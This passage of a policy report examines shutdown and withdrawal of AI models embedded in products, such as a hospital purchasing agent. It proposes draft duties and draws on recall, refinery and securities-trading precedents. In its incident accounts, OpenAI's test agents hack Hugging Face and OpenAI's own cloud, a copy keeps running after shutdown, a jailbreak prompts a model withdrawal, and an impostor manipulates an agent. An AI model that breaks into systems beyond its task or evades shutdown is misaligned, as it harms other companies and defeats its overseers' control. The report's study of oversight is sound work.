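Even that figure is somewhat too high, because NHTSA leaves out vehicles that manufacturers report as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. NHTSA also cannot verify the manufacturers' numbers. For an AI model, the stolen and exported copies might matter most.

The rate was about 80% when manufacturers had a remedy ready within 60 days, and about 50% when owners had to wait a year. Newer vehicles also had higher rates, probably in part because their owners still visit dealers. These are correlations, and the regulator had no data on how much owners worried about each defect. Still, the correlations suggest that a developer should keep in touch with its customers and have a safe replacement ready when it announces a withdrawal.

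Deleting a withdrawn model takes less effort than taking a recalled car to a garage, but the customer loses something useful instead of getting it repaired. Remote updates can help with both problems. NHTSA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that manufacturers can carry out a growing number of recalls this way. If 500 hospitals received only a letter and responded at the same rate as vehicle owners, 195 would still be running the model more than a year later.

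### The dispute over open weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot enforce an expiring permission, because users can run the weights in any program. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, pointed out that users had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month. He argued that no developer could withdraw files held by millions of people. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which releases open models. thezvi, who wanted a stronger version of California's SB 1047, agreed that developers could not withdraw the files but disagreed with Brooks about what should follow from that.

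One view is that the decision has to come before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that developers of open models cannot revoke access or update safeguards, according to CEPA, a think tank. In June, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and add a new classifier because it hosted the model. If it had released the weights, it could have done neither for the copies already downloaded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the concern globally, asking how far AI could spread before an international off switch became infeasible.

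This view does not require a ban on all open models. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* quotes Amodei as saying that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A developer could release weak models freely and test powerful ones more thoroughly. It could also offer a model through its own service for some months before deciding whether to release the weights, although some dangers might appear only after users modify the model.

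Defenders of open release reply that a duty to shut down every copy would amount to a ban, and that the benefits of openness outweigh the loss of control. In July 2026 more than 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged the US government not to restrict open weights, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026). In their letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the companies argue that outsiders can examine open models and find their faults, while a few closed models create "single points of failure". Many of them profit from open models or from the chips that run them.

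The intrusion at Hugging Face that month gave them a practical example. According to ComplexDiscovery, the company said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. A hospital with its own copy of an open model could likewise have kept its purchasing agent running through the June withdrawal of Fable 5. Because a developer cannot withdraw an open model, its users are also protected from mistaken or unjustified withdrawals.

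Some critics also doubt that withdrawing one model achieves much. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, notes that two Chinese developers released capable open models at about the time of the June order, but concedes that this does not prove the models matched Mythos. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the US government's complaints about Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, so the government should act against that conduct and leave open weights alone.

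The objection about a ban is correct for a duty that covers every copy. It does not apply to a duty limited to copies the developer controls, which SB 1047 eventually adopted, but that duty leaves out the copies nobody can recall. The AI Kill Switch Act is similar. The U.S. House text would probably not cover a developer that only published weights and did not run the model for others. How a developer releases weights is only one factor for the Secretary to consider when updating the definitions.

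Much of the dispute therefore depends on how likely testing is to miss a serious danger that people discover after release. If a comparable model is already public, one more release adds little risk, and keeping the model closed gives up real benefits. The case for waiting is much stronger when a model is well ahead of every open one, because a mistaken release would be permanent, whereas the developer could still release the model after a delay.

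### What hosts and repositories can still do

Even if nobody can withdraw every copy of an open model, several organisations can make it harder to obtain or run.

| Action | What it can stop | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A repository removes the files | New downloads from that site | Existing copies, other sites and renamed versions |
| A hosting provider stops offering the model | Every product that uses its hosted version | Copies that customers load onto rented machines themselves |
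| A cloud company suspends an account | A known user's copy on its machines | Other cloud companies and privately owned machines |
| A product maker updates its product | Products that connect and install the update | Other companies' products built on the same weights |

A repository can do the most to limit a model's spread in the first hours after release. At Llama 3's rate of eight million downloads a month, users would download a model more than 250,000 times in the first day. Many of those downloads would probably be automatic repeats, so there would be fewer separate copies, but a few copies would be enough to put the model on other sites.

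Hosting providers have more influence over very large models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few hospitals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it or use a hosted version. Ansari rates a cloud company's power to refuse service as deployable today, but notes that customers can move to a country with looser rules and that this power doesn't extend to machines on customers' own premises.

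A host has to recognise the model before it can act. It can compare a file's fingerprint with the original's, but changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, so a fine-tuned copy would not match. The protected areas that stop a hospital from copying licensed weights can make the model even harder to recognise, because they also hide a customer's work from the cloud company. The host might then have to rely on attestation, reports from other users or an investigation of the account.

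These measures work better for embedded products than for secret copies. The company that sells hospitals a purchasing agent is identifiable and has customers and usually a cloud account. If it builds the agent on open weights, it can still hold the order queue and stop its own copy, even though the model's developer can do neither. But someone who wants the model for an attack can keep a modified copy on a private machine and ignore every notice.

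## Who should be able to trigger a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it can reach, and only if somebody decides to do so. The process for making that decision is part of the shutdown function. Even a switch that works perfectly won't help if nobody detects the danger, or if the person who detects it has no authority to act.

### Warnings that people misread

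The operators at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte blamed high-pressure alarms on water in the pipes, a problem they had seen many times. After DuPont installed an incinerator in 2011, liquid often collected in the waste-gas pipes and raised the pressure. Draining the pipes "just became a normal response", according to an investigator for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

The alarms began at 2:51 am on 15 November 2014. According to AIHA (2019), a professional association for workplace health, a worker opened two sets of drain valves, and liquid methyl mercaptan escaped and vaporised. Investigators told The Texas Tribune (2015) that the floor where it escaped had no detector for the gas.

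The pressure alarms worked, but they did not show which liquid was in the pipes. A gas detector would have gone off only once the leak began, so the operators also needed a way to check the liquid before opening the valves. Similarly, a sudden rise in the hospital purchasing agent's saline orders might come from a fault or from a flu outbreak, and the number of patients admitted that week would help staff tell which.

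In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI had warnings well before its agents reached another company. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, and the date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
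| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI received another alert | Staff began to investigate |
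| 20 July | The two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible, and blocked the test |

OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. The four days in Perez's account match the time since the public disclosure.

Hugging Face could protect itself without knowing who the intruder was, but the agents kept running. On 19 July they broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

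OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under the approach it used in June, staff needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

### What a machine can detect

An automatic trigger needs a measurement and a limit to compare it with. Some dangers in an embedded model are easy to check this way, while others depend on what an order or reply means. The table gives illustrative signs of trouble in the purchasing agent.

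| Sign of trouble | Can software apply a limit? | Who is likely to see it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An order is over three times the usual size | Yes | Product maker |
| The agent places 60 orders in an hour instead of ten | Yes | Product maker |
| The agent tries to use an account outside its approved list | Yes | Product maker or the account's owner |
| An order has the right quantity of the wrong solution | Only in part; a pharmacist may need to judge | Hospital |
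| A series of reasonable steps takes the agent beyond its task | Only in part; someone must decide where the task ends | Product maker |
| Many products start making similar mistakes after a model update | Only in part; someone must find the common cause | Developer or cloud company |
| A researcher finds a way around the model's safeguards | No; experts must judge how serious it is | Researcher or developer |

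Software may still help with gradual drift. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. But when violations are rare, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

Suppose a monitoring model reads every order from 200 hospitals, catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If each hospital places 100 orders a day, the total is 7.3 million orders a year. If each hospital's agent produces one bad order every two years, about 100 of those orders are bad. The monitor would catch 95 of them and raise about 73,000 false alarms, or roughly 770 for each bad order caught.

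That is about one false alarm a day at each hospital. Freezing the queue every time would far exceed the limit of one false stop a month, so each alarm should hold only the suspicious order.

Human triggers have a different weakness, because people may understand a warning and still carry on. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore. OpenAI is going further by building a way to end its own tests automatically if staff do not answer an alert.

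### How strong must the evidence be?

The evidence needed for a stop depends on what the stop would cost. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm a stop would prevent and *C* is the cost of stopping, then a stop is worthwhile when:

- *p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a bad order costs the hospital $4,000, and a buyer paid $40 an hour takes six minutes to check an order. Each check costs $4, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a bad order is above 1 in 1,000. About 1 in 770 of the monitor's alarms is correct, so checking the orders it flags is just worthwhile.

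The same alarm could not justify suspending the agent at all 200 hospitals for a day, which would require about 2,000 hours of extra staff time, costing $80,000. To justify it, the product maker would need to expect at least 20 bad orders that day, or a more serious harm, such as an error that could kill a patient.

A product needs shutdown controls that vary in scope. Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product that Axios describes, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. Weak evidence can justify stopping a single request while someone looks for stronger evidence.

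That search may involve several companies. The developer might notice a fault across many products but can't check a hospital's storeroom. Hospital staff can do that, but they can't tell whether other hospitals have the same problem. The lawyer interviewed by TechTarget said that customers, especially large companies, do not always know when a vendor has turned on an AI feature.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that supports the American bill, warns that a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people. Even contact may not be enough, since OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch three days before they realised that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

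### Who may recommend a stop, and who may order it?

In a refinery, the worker who notices a hazard may not be the person who can shut the plant down safely. Federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees have a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal does not shut down the plant.

California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its rule, in the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, covers only petroleum refineries. Perez explains that the rule requires employers to let any employee recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

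This division suits a refinery because a badly executed stop can cause an accident. Holding a hospital's order queue is much safer, so the storekeeper should be able to do it without asking. Wider stops affect more people and need someone who can see more of the evidence. One possible division is:

| Action | Who may recommend it | Who may order it | What evidence is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
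| Hold the queue | Anyone at the hospital | Any employee who handles stock | A reason to doubt an order |
| Suspend one hospital's agent | Any hospital employee | Purchasing manager or the product maker's on-call engineer | A bad order that nobody can explain |
| Suspend the agent everywhere | Any hospital, the cloud company or the developer | The product maker's on-call engineer | The same fault at two hospitals, or a fault in shared software |
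| Withdraw the model | Any product maker or outside researcher | A named official at the developer, with a deputy always available | A dangerous fault in the model that narrower stops cannot contain |

The storekeeper's direct power matters because the saline order goes out in ten minutes. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem and gives them another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Those response times may suit a long-running test, but they could let a purchasing agent send the order before anyone had decided whether to stop it.

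Someone who raises an alarm also needs to know that it worked. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. Perez recounts that they saw little or no response, and about 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A storekeeper who presses "hold" and sees no change might start cancelling orders by phone, including ones the hospital needs. The screen should confirm that the queue has stopped and name the person reviewing it.

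### Stop commands from strangers

An agent that obeys every stop command is also dangerous. Perez describes a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, then told the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator rights. The agent did so, relying mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation, without checking further.

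A safer design would send the shutdown command to conventional software that checks the sender's account, instead of asking the model to decide who sent it. It would also separate stopping the agent from deleting files or transferring control. Many employees can be allowed to pause the queue, because a mistaken pause is easy to undo. Restarting the agent needs stronger proof of identity, because an impostor could bring the hazard back.

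Some people will misuse a shutdown button if it is easy to press. One British rail operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, and London's railway byelaws allow fines for using an alarm "without reasonable cause". Unlike an escalator's stop button, a software button can record who pressed it. But if a hospital punished honest mistakes as well as pranks, its staff would be slower to press the button when it mattered.

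Shutdown commands between companies need checks too. If someone calls a cloud company claiming to speak for a developer, the cloud company could call back on a number the two companies agreed in advance, or ask for a digitally signed order that names the model and expires soon. For a model that helps run a waterworks, where a false stop could do serious harm, the cloud company might require approval from two people. The second approval would slow a genuine emergency stop as well as an impostor.

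### The dispute over the June order

In June 2026 Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5, but it disagreed with the US government about whether the evidence justified doing so. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both positions. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

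If that was right, waiting for someone to use the weapon would have been reckless, and a company that earned money from the model was a poor sole judge of the risk. Regulators sometimes act on early evidence. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had made a finding about the cause, although two aircraft had already crashed.

Anthropic replied that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models on such evidence would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

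If other models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented little harm, however serious the jailbreak sounded. The government's best answer is that a demonstration shows only what one tester tried, and the same technique might have produced something worse from such a capable model. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which side was right.

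Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but uncertain. The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation, but it is much less clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. He also calls the order "standardless", because there was no established test for how dangerous a model had to be or what evidence was enough.

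Without such a test, political motives are hard to rule out. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order while his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. These facts do not prove that the order was a reprisal, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to check.

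Anthropic did not object to government authority in principle. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and process. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

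### Should the government have an emergency power?

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that a dedicated law would be better than improvisation. Congressman Ted Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use export law "awkwardly" in June, and that the bill would provide clear authority and a response proportionate to the incident. In his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu compares the bill to car crash testing and says it would not slow model development. He also points to further cases of AI models hacking other companies during testing, which by then included models from Anthropic and Meta.

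A government power to trigger shutdowns would matter most if a company refused to act, or if an emergency involved several companies at once. ControlAI imagines a regulator that learns of an imminent danger and has to stop all the companies' systems quickly, which no single developer could do.

It is hard to choose a trigger that permits early action without inviting abuse. The bill requires a finding that one of its listed incidents has occurred, which would make a purely political order harder to justify. But that trigger probably would not have covered the reported jailbreak in June, and on Tom's Hardware's reading of the bill, it probably would not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion either.

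Older laws differ on whether a regulator can act in an emergency without a court order. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue its own emergency order when going to court first is impractical, but that order lasts at most 60 days.

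Court review does not always restrain a determined government. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the measure, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". Perez recounts that the department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect, and that an appeals court later ruled this was not contempt.

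The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a 60-day limit would not have shortened them. A court or independent assessor would have had to examine the jailbreak within days to make a difference, and the government would have had to show them its evidence.

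## What would a meaningful requirement say?

A rule on who may order a shutdown does not settle how quickly or how reliably the product must stop, and no law in force sets either figure for a running model. The draft below sets both, using illustrative numbers. It was written for this report, drawing on process-safety practice and recent experience with AI, and is not the text of any law or bill.

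### A draft in eleven clauses

1. Scope: the requirement covers every product in which a model can act without a person approving each action, and every model supplied to such a product.
2. Hazards and triggers: the product maker lists the hazards it can foresee, the measurement or report that starts a shutdown for each, and the people who may start one by hand.
3. Safe state: the product maker and the customer define a safe state for each hazard, and how long the customer can remain in it.
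4. Response time: the product reaches its safe state in less than half the time available before harm, and each company in the chain has a stated part of that time.
5. Share stopped: after an order to withdraw a model, the developer and the hosting provider stop 99% of requests within ten minutes and 99.9% within an hour. Product makers commit to a similar figure for their products' actions.
6. Reliability: each hazard has a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD), with written reasons for the number.
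7. Independence: no single fault or account can both cause the hazard and disable the shutdown, and the shutdown works without the model's cooperation.
8. Testing: the companies test the whole chain at a stated interval and after relevant changes, and estimate the share of hidden faults that the test would reveal.
9. Fallback: after a safety withdrawal, the product switches only to a model or process that the withdrawal does not cover and that someone has cleared for the same hazard.
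10. Records: each company logs who ordered a stop, when its part stopped and which actions were still under way, in storage that the model cannot change.
11. Restart: someone who did not write the fix certifies that the product meets stated conditions.

The table applies these clauses to the hospital purchasing agent, whose maker has 200 hospital customers.

| Clause | Value for the purchasing agent | Reason | Who has the duty |
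| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Covered, because it sends orders unattended | What a product can do matters more than what its model cost to train | Product maker |
| Hazards and triggers | An order over three times the usual size, or a storekeeper's "hold" | Software can catch a wrong size, and people may catch other mistakes | Product maker; hospital for the usual sizes |
| Safe state | Nothing leaves the queue without a named employee's approval, for up to three days | The hospital still needs supplies | Product maker; hospital for the staff |
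| Response time | Two minutes, out of at least ten available | A failed first attempt leaves time for a second | Product maker |
| Share stopped | 95% of queues within two minutes, and 99% within ten | With a PFD of 0.04, about eight of the 200 queues would miss the first stop, and staff would need to telephone those hospitals | Product maker for queues; developer and cloud company for requests |
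| Reliability | PFD of at most 0.04 | The hospital accepts one oversized order every fifty years | Hospital sets it; product maker meets it |
| Independence | The size check has its own program and account, and calls no model | An update to the agent should not disable the check | Product maker |
| Testing | Every three months, revealing 90% of hidden faults | A test that revealed only 70% would leave the PFD just over the limit | Product maker and hospital; developer and cloud company join once a year |
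| Fallback | Orders wait for a buyer until a cleared model is available | A router might otherwise choose another copy of the withdrawn model | Product maker; developer and cloud company send the safety signal |
| Records | A log of every order and stop, kept for a year | Staff need to find orders that have already gone out | Product maker; cloud company for request counts |
| Restart | Staff cancel the old orders and approve every new one for a week | The queue still holds the order that caused the stop | Product maker; hospital for its own restart |

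With the fault rate used in earlier examples, quarterly tests that reveal 90% of faults give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.018. Under a PFD limit of 0.04, staff could also switch the check off for maintenance for about eight days a year.

### How contracts pass the duties on

The product maker has most of the duties, but it cannot withdraw the model from other companies' products or staff the hospital's telephones, so it needs enforceable promises from the others.

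| Contract | The supplier promises to | The buyer promises to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and cloud company | Send a signed withdrawal order that identifies the weights | Block the model within ten minutes, at any hour, and report the requests it still answers |
| Cloud company and product maker | Pass on a safety withdrawal within one minute, marked as such | Label each hospital's requests, keep a contact on call and disclose any other route to the model |
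| Product maker and hospital | Hold the queue within two minutes and share test results | Supply the usual order sizes, report bad orders and take part in tests |

Lawyers already write similar terms for other purposes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide to the EU AI Act, advises developers to require prompt reports of changes to a model, rights to audit the licensee, and compensation if the licensee's breach leads to a fine. Reports and audits would help with a shutdown. Compensation comes too late to stop an order, but the prospect of paying it gives the licensee a reason to keep its promises.

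Contracts also settle questions that are hard to answer after an accident. Nikki Bhargava, the lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, says that if a customer fine-tunes a vendor's model and it causes harm, someone has to work out how the model, the data and the customer's oversight interacted. She adds that some states will not accept "we don't control the model" as a defence.

### What changes with each way of embedding

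Some clauses depend on who holds the weights.

| Way of embedding | What changes | What becomes impossible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own API | The developer also has the hosting provider's duties | Nothing |
| A cloud company's platform | The response time includes the developer's request to the cloud company, which counts the traffic | Nothing |
| Licensed weights on a customer's machines | If a stop order does not arrive, the model runs until its permission expires, perhaps a day later | A guaranteed share stopped, if the customer removes the permission check |
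| Weights on a device | The companies test a sample of devices, and measure the share stopped by device | A ten-minute withdrawal from devices that are offline |
| Openly released weights and modified copies | The product maker takes over the withdrawal duty for its own copies | Withdrawal by the developer, and its control over restarts |

The clauses about the order queue remain in every row, because the queue is outside the model. Regulating only the product maker could make the product less safe, even though the unchanged clauses may make it seem the simplest option.

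### Why a rule on one company can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and a product maker that adapts the developer's technology for a particular market. In the model, a regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses how much safety to build in, and the product maker decides how much to add. A version of the paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS).

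In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Let *a* be the safety the developer provides and *b* the safety the product maker adds. If they split the revenue equally and all the model's other constants are 1, then:

- Developer's profit = ½(*a* + *b*) − *a*²
- Product maker's profit = ½(*a* + *b*) − *b*²

Without a rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earned. Each stops at 0.25, for a total of 0.50.

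Now suppose the regulator requires the product maker to deliver total safety of at least 0.49. If the developer provides nothing, the product maker must supply all 0.49. Its share of the revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.240, so it still makes a small profit and complies. The developer's profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245, so it prefers to do nothing. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

| Rule | Developer provides | Product maker adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Product maker's profit |
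| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| At least 0.49 from the product maker | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| At least 1.0 from the product maker | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| At least 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the product maker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The table keeps the equal split throughout. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the companies renegotiate the split under the weak rule, and final safety still falls to 0.49.

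With an equal split, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A minimum of 0.50 leaves safety unchanged, and only a higher one improves it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful range exists for any split in which both companies get a share, and find that it widens as the developer's share grows. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

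The third row of the table shows that a strict rule on the product maker alone can work, but leaves that company with no profit. With a minimum for each company, safety is just as high and both earn more than they would without a rule. Each can afford to invest because it knows the other must too. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule on product makers alone to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but exempts their suppliers. He also stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Its assumptions are that companies always comply and that one company's safety work can replace the other's. The second assumption is often false for shutdowns. For example, a product maker's size check cannot replace the developer's ability to withdraw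 an AI model that helps people break into computers.

That strengthens the case for binding both companies. If a law only required what product makers already do, developers could cut back on withdrawal drills and point to the product makers' safeguards. The draft therefore gives the developer and the hosting provider measurable duties of their own.

### Companies that modify models

A product maker may also change the model. Williams and colleagues use the term "downstream developer" for any company that fine-tunes another company's model or builds software around it that alters what it can do. The purchasing agent's maker would probably qualify even if it never changed the weights. There are many such companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

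Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new training data is harmless, so a rule on the original developer can miss dangers that appear later. Williams and colleagues compare three responses to this problem.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulate the companies that modify models | The regulator can act directly against a dangerous change | Many small firms face new costs, and may not know enough about the original model to comply |
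| Make the original developer guard against later changes | The rule covers fewer companies, which have more resources | The developer cannot predict every change, and may ban useful ones |
| Clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | Small firms face little extra cost | Courts act after the harm, and companies can ignore guidance |

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties for the original developer, while regulators monitor whether modified models cause harm. If companies that modify models also need regulation, they suggest covering only those that change an already regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. Those companies would have to register and show that the risk remained acceptable.

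By contrast, according to Orrick, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if it has significantly changed the model's abilities, generality or systemic risk. One sign of this is that the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so few product makers would reach that level.

A shutdown requirement should include a simpler duty that applies even to small modifications. A company that fine-tunes a model should register which model it started from and how to reach its on-call staff, so that a safety withdrawal of the original can also cover the modified copy. Registration takes a few minutes, and without it the original model's developer may not know whom to warn.

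### A working precedent in securities trading

Securities regulators already require companies to control software that places orders for other people. In the United States, a broker that gives customers electronic access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). Its controls must reject orders that are too large, are badly priced, appear to be duplicates or would take a customer over its credit limit. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", review them every year and have its chief executive certify them.

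The broker may assign some compliance checks to another registered broker that knows the final customer better, but it remains responsible for them. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, adds that the contract must specify each control and each party's responsibilities. The broker can use an outside supplier's tools, but it cannot rely on the supplier's assurance that they work. *Market Access Rule*, by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, describes firms that relied on outside tools without checking them properly or understanding how they worked.

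The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explicitly requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to shut its system down without disrupting the market, and to test those arrangements every year. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client sent each one. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event that causes them. The firm must test how regulators and exchanges would reach its staff outside trading hours.

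*Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, allows a firm to use several systems and procedures for this instead of a single button, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. Exchanges also need their own switch, because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cancel a member's orders when, for example, the member is technically unable to do so.

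These rules also cover long chains of customers. A firm that lets a client trade through its market access must run its own checks on the client's orders, separate from the client's. If the client passes that access on to others, the firm must be able to tell their orders apart, though it need not know who they are. A cloud company could label requests in the same way, which would let it stop one hospital's agent without learning anything about the hospital's patients.

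Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million in 2012 when it was slow to stop a faulty trading system (SEC 2013). In late July, the firm incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to market. On 1 August, the error activated a defective function that Knight had left in the system for years. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the system sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders.

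An internal system at Knight Capital sent staff 97 emails that pointed to an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the fault. Its risk monitor was not linked to the order system, so it could not stop the orders automatically. The firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If the loss built up evenly, stopping after two minutes would have limited it to about $20 million.

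Rule 15c3-5 was already in force but did not prevent the loss. The SEC found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, rather than considering what would happen if its order system malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had lost.

Trading firms have a strong reason to stop quickly because they lose their own money. When an embedded model fails, the hospital may bear most of the loss, so a penalty has to provide more of the incentive to stop. Software can check the price and quantity of a securities order, but many dangerous AI outputs have no comparable values to check. The precedent therefore fits the purchasing agent much better than a model that gives medical advice.

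### Who checks, and what happens after a failure?

A company's own test would miss many faults in other companies' systems, so the draft needs a joint drill. Once a year, an outside assessor could pick 20 products at random and choose the hour of the drill. The developer would order the model withdrawn from those products, the cloud company would block it, and the product makers would put their products into their safe states. After 15 minutes, they would restore service in stages.

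The assessor should compare the cloud company's request counts with the product makers' logs and, for purchasing agents, the suppliers' records of orders. A second route to the model might not appear in the cloud company's figures, but orders placed through it would still reach the suppliers. The assessor should also start from ways the product could fail, which Knight's reviews did not do.

If all 20 products stopped, the assessor could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 14% of the developer's products would have kept running that day. Testing 60 products with the same result would lower that figure to about 5%. The companies should therefore publish the number of products tested alongside the result. They should also publish the time taken to stop 99% of requests, the number of products that kept running and the size of the largest of these. They can withhold details that would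 help an attacker.

A requirement should penalise a company for skipping a drill, hiding a result or leaving a known fault unrepaired, but not for failing a drill, because that would encourage companies to make drills easy. A failure in a real emergency should carry a penalty even if the company fixes the fault afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, would excuse technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days. Requiring the chief executive to certify compliance each year, as Rule 15c3-5 does, would make it harder for a company to claim that its senior managers didn't know about a problem.

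### Objections to the draft

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.04 may suggest more precision than anyone's knowledge of the purchasing agent supports, because it depends on a guess about how often oversized orders occur. But response time and the number of successful tests are easy to measure. The PFD is still a useful target if the company has to explain it. SEC staff take this approach to credit limits. They leave the amount to the broker's judgement but expect the broker to show why it chose that amount and how the limit reduces its exposure.

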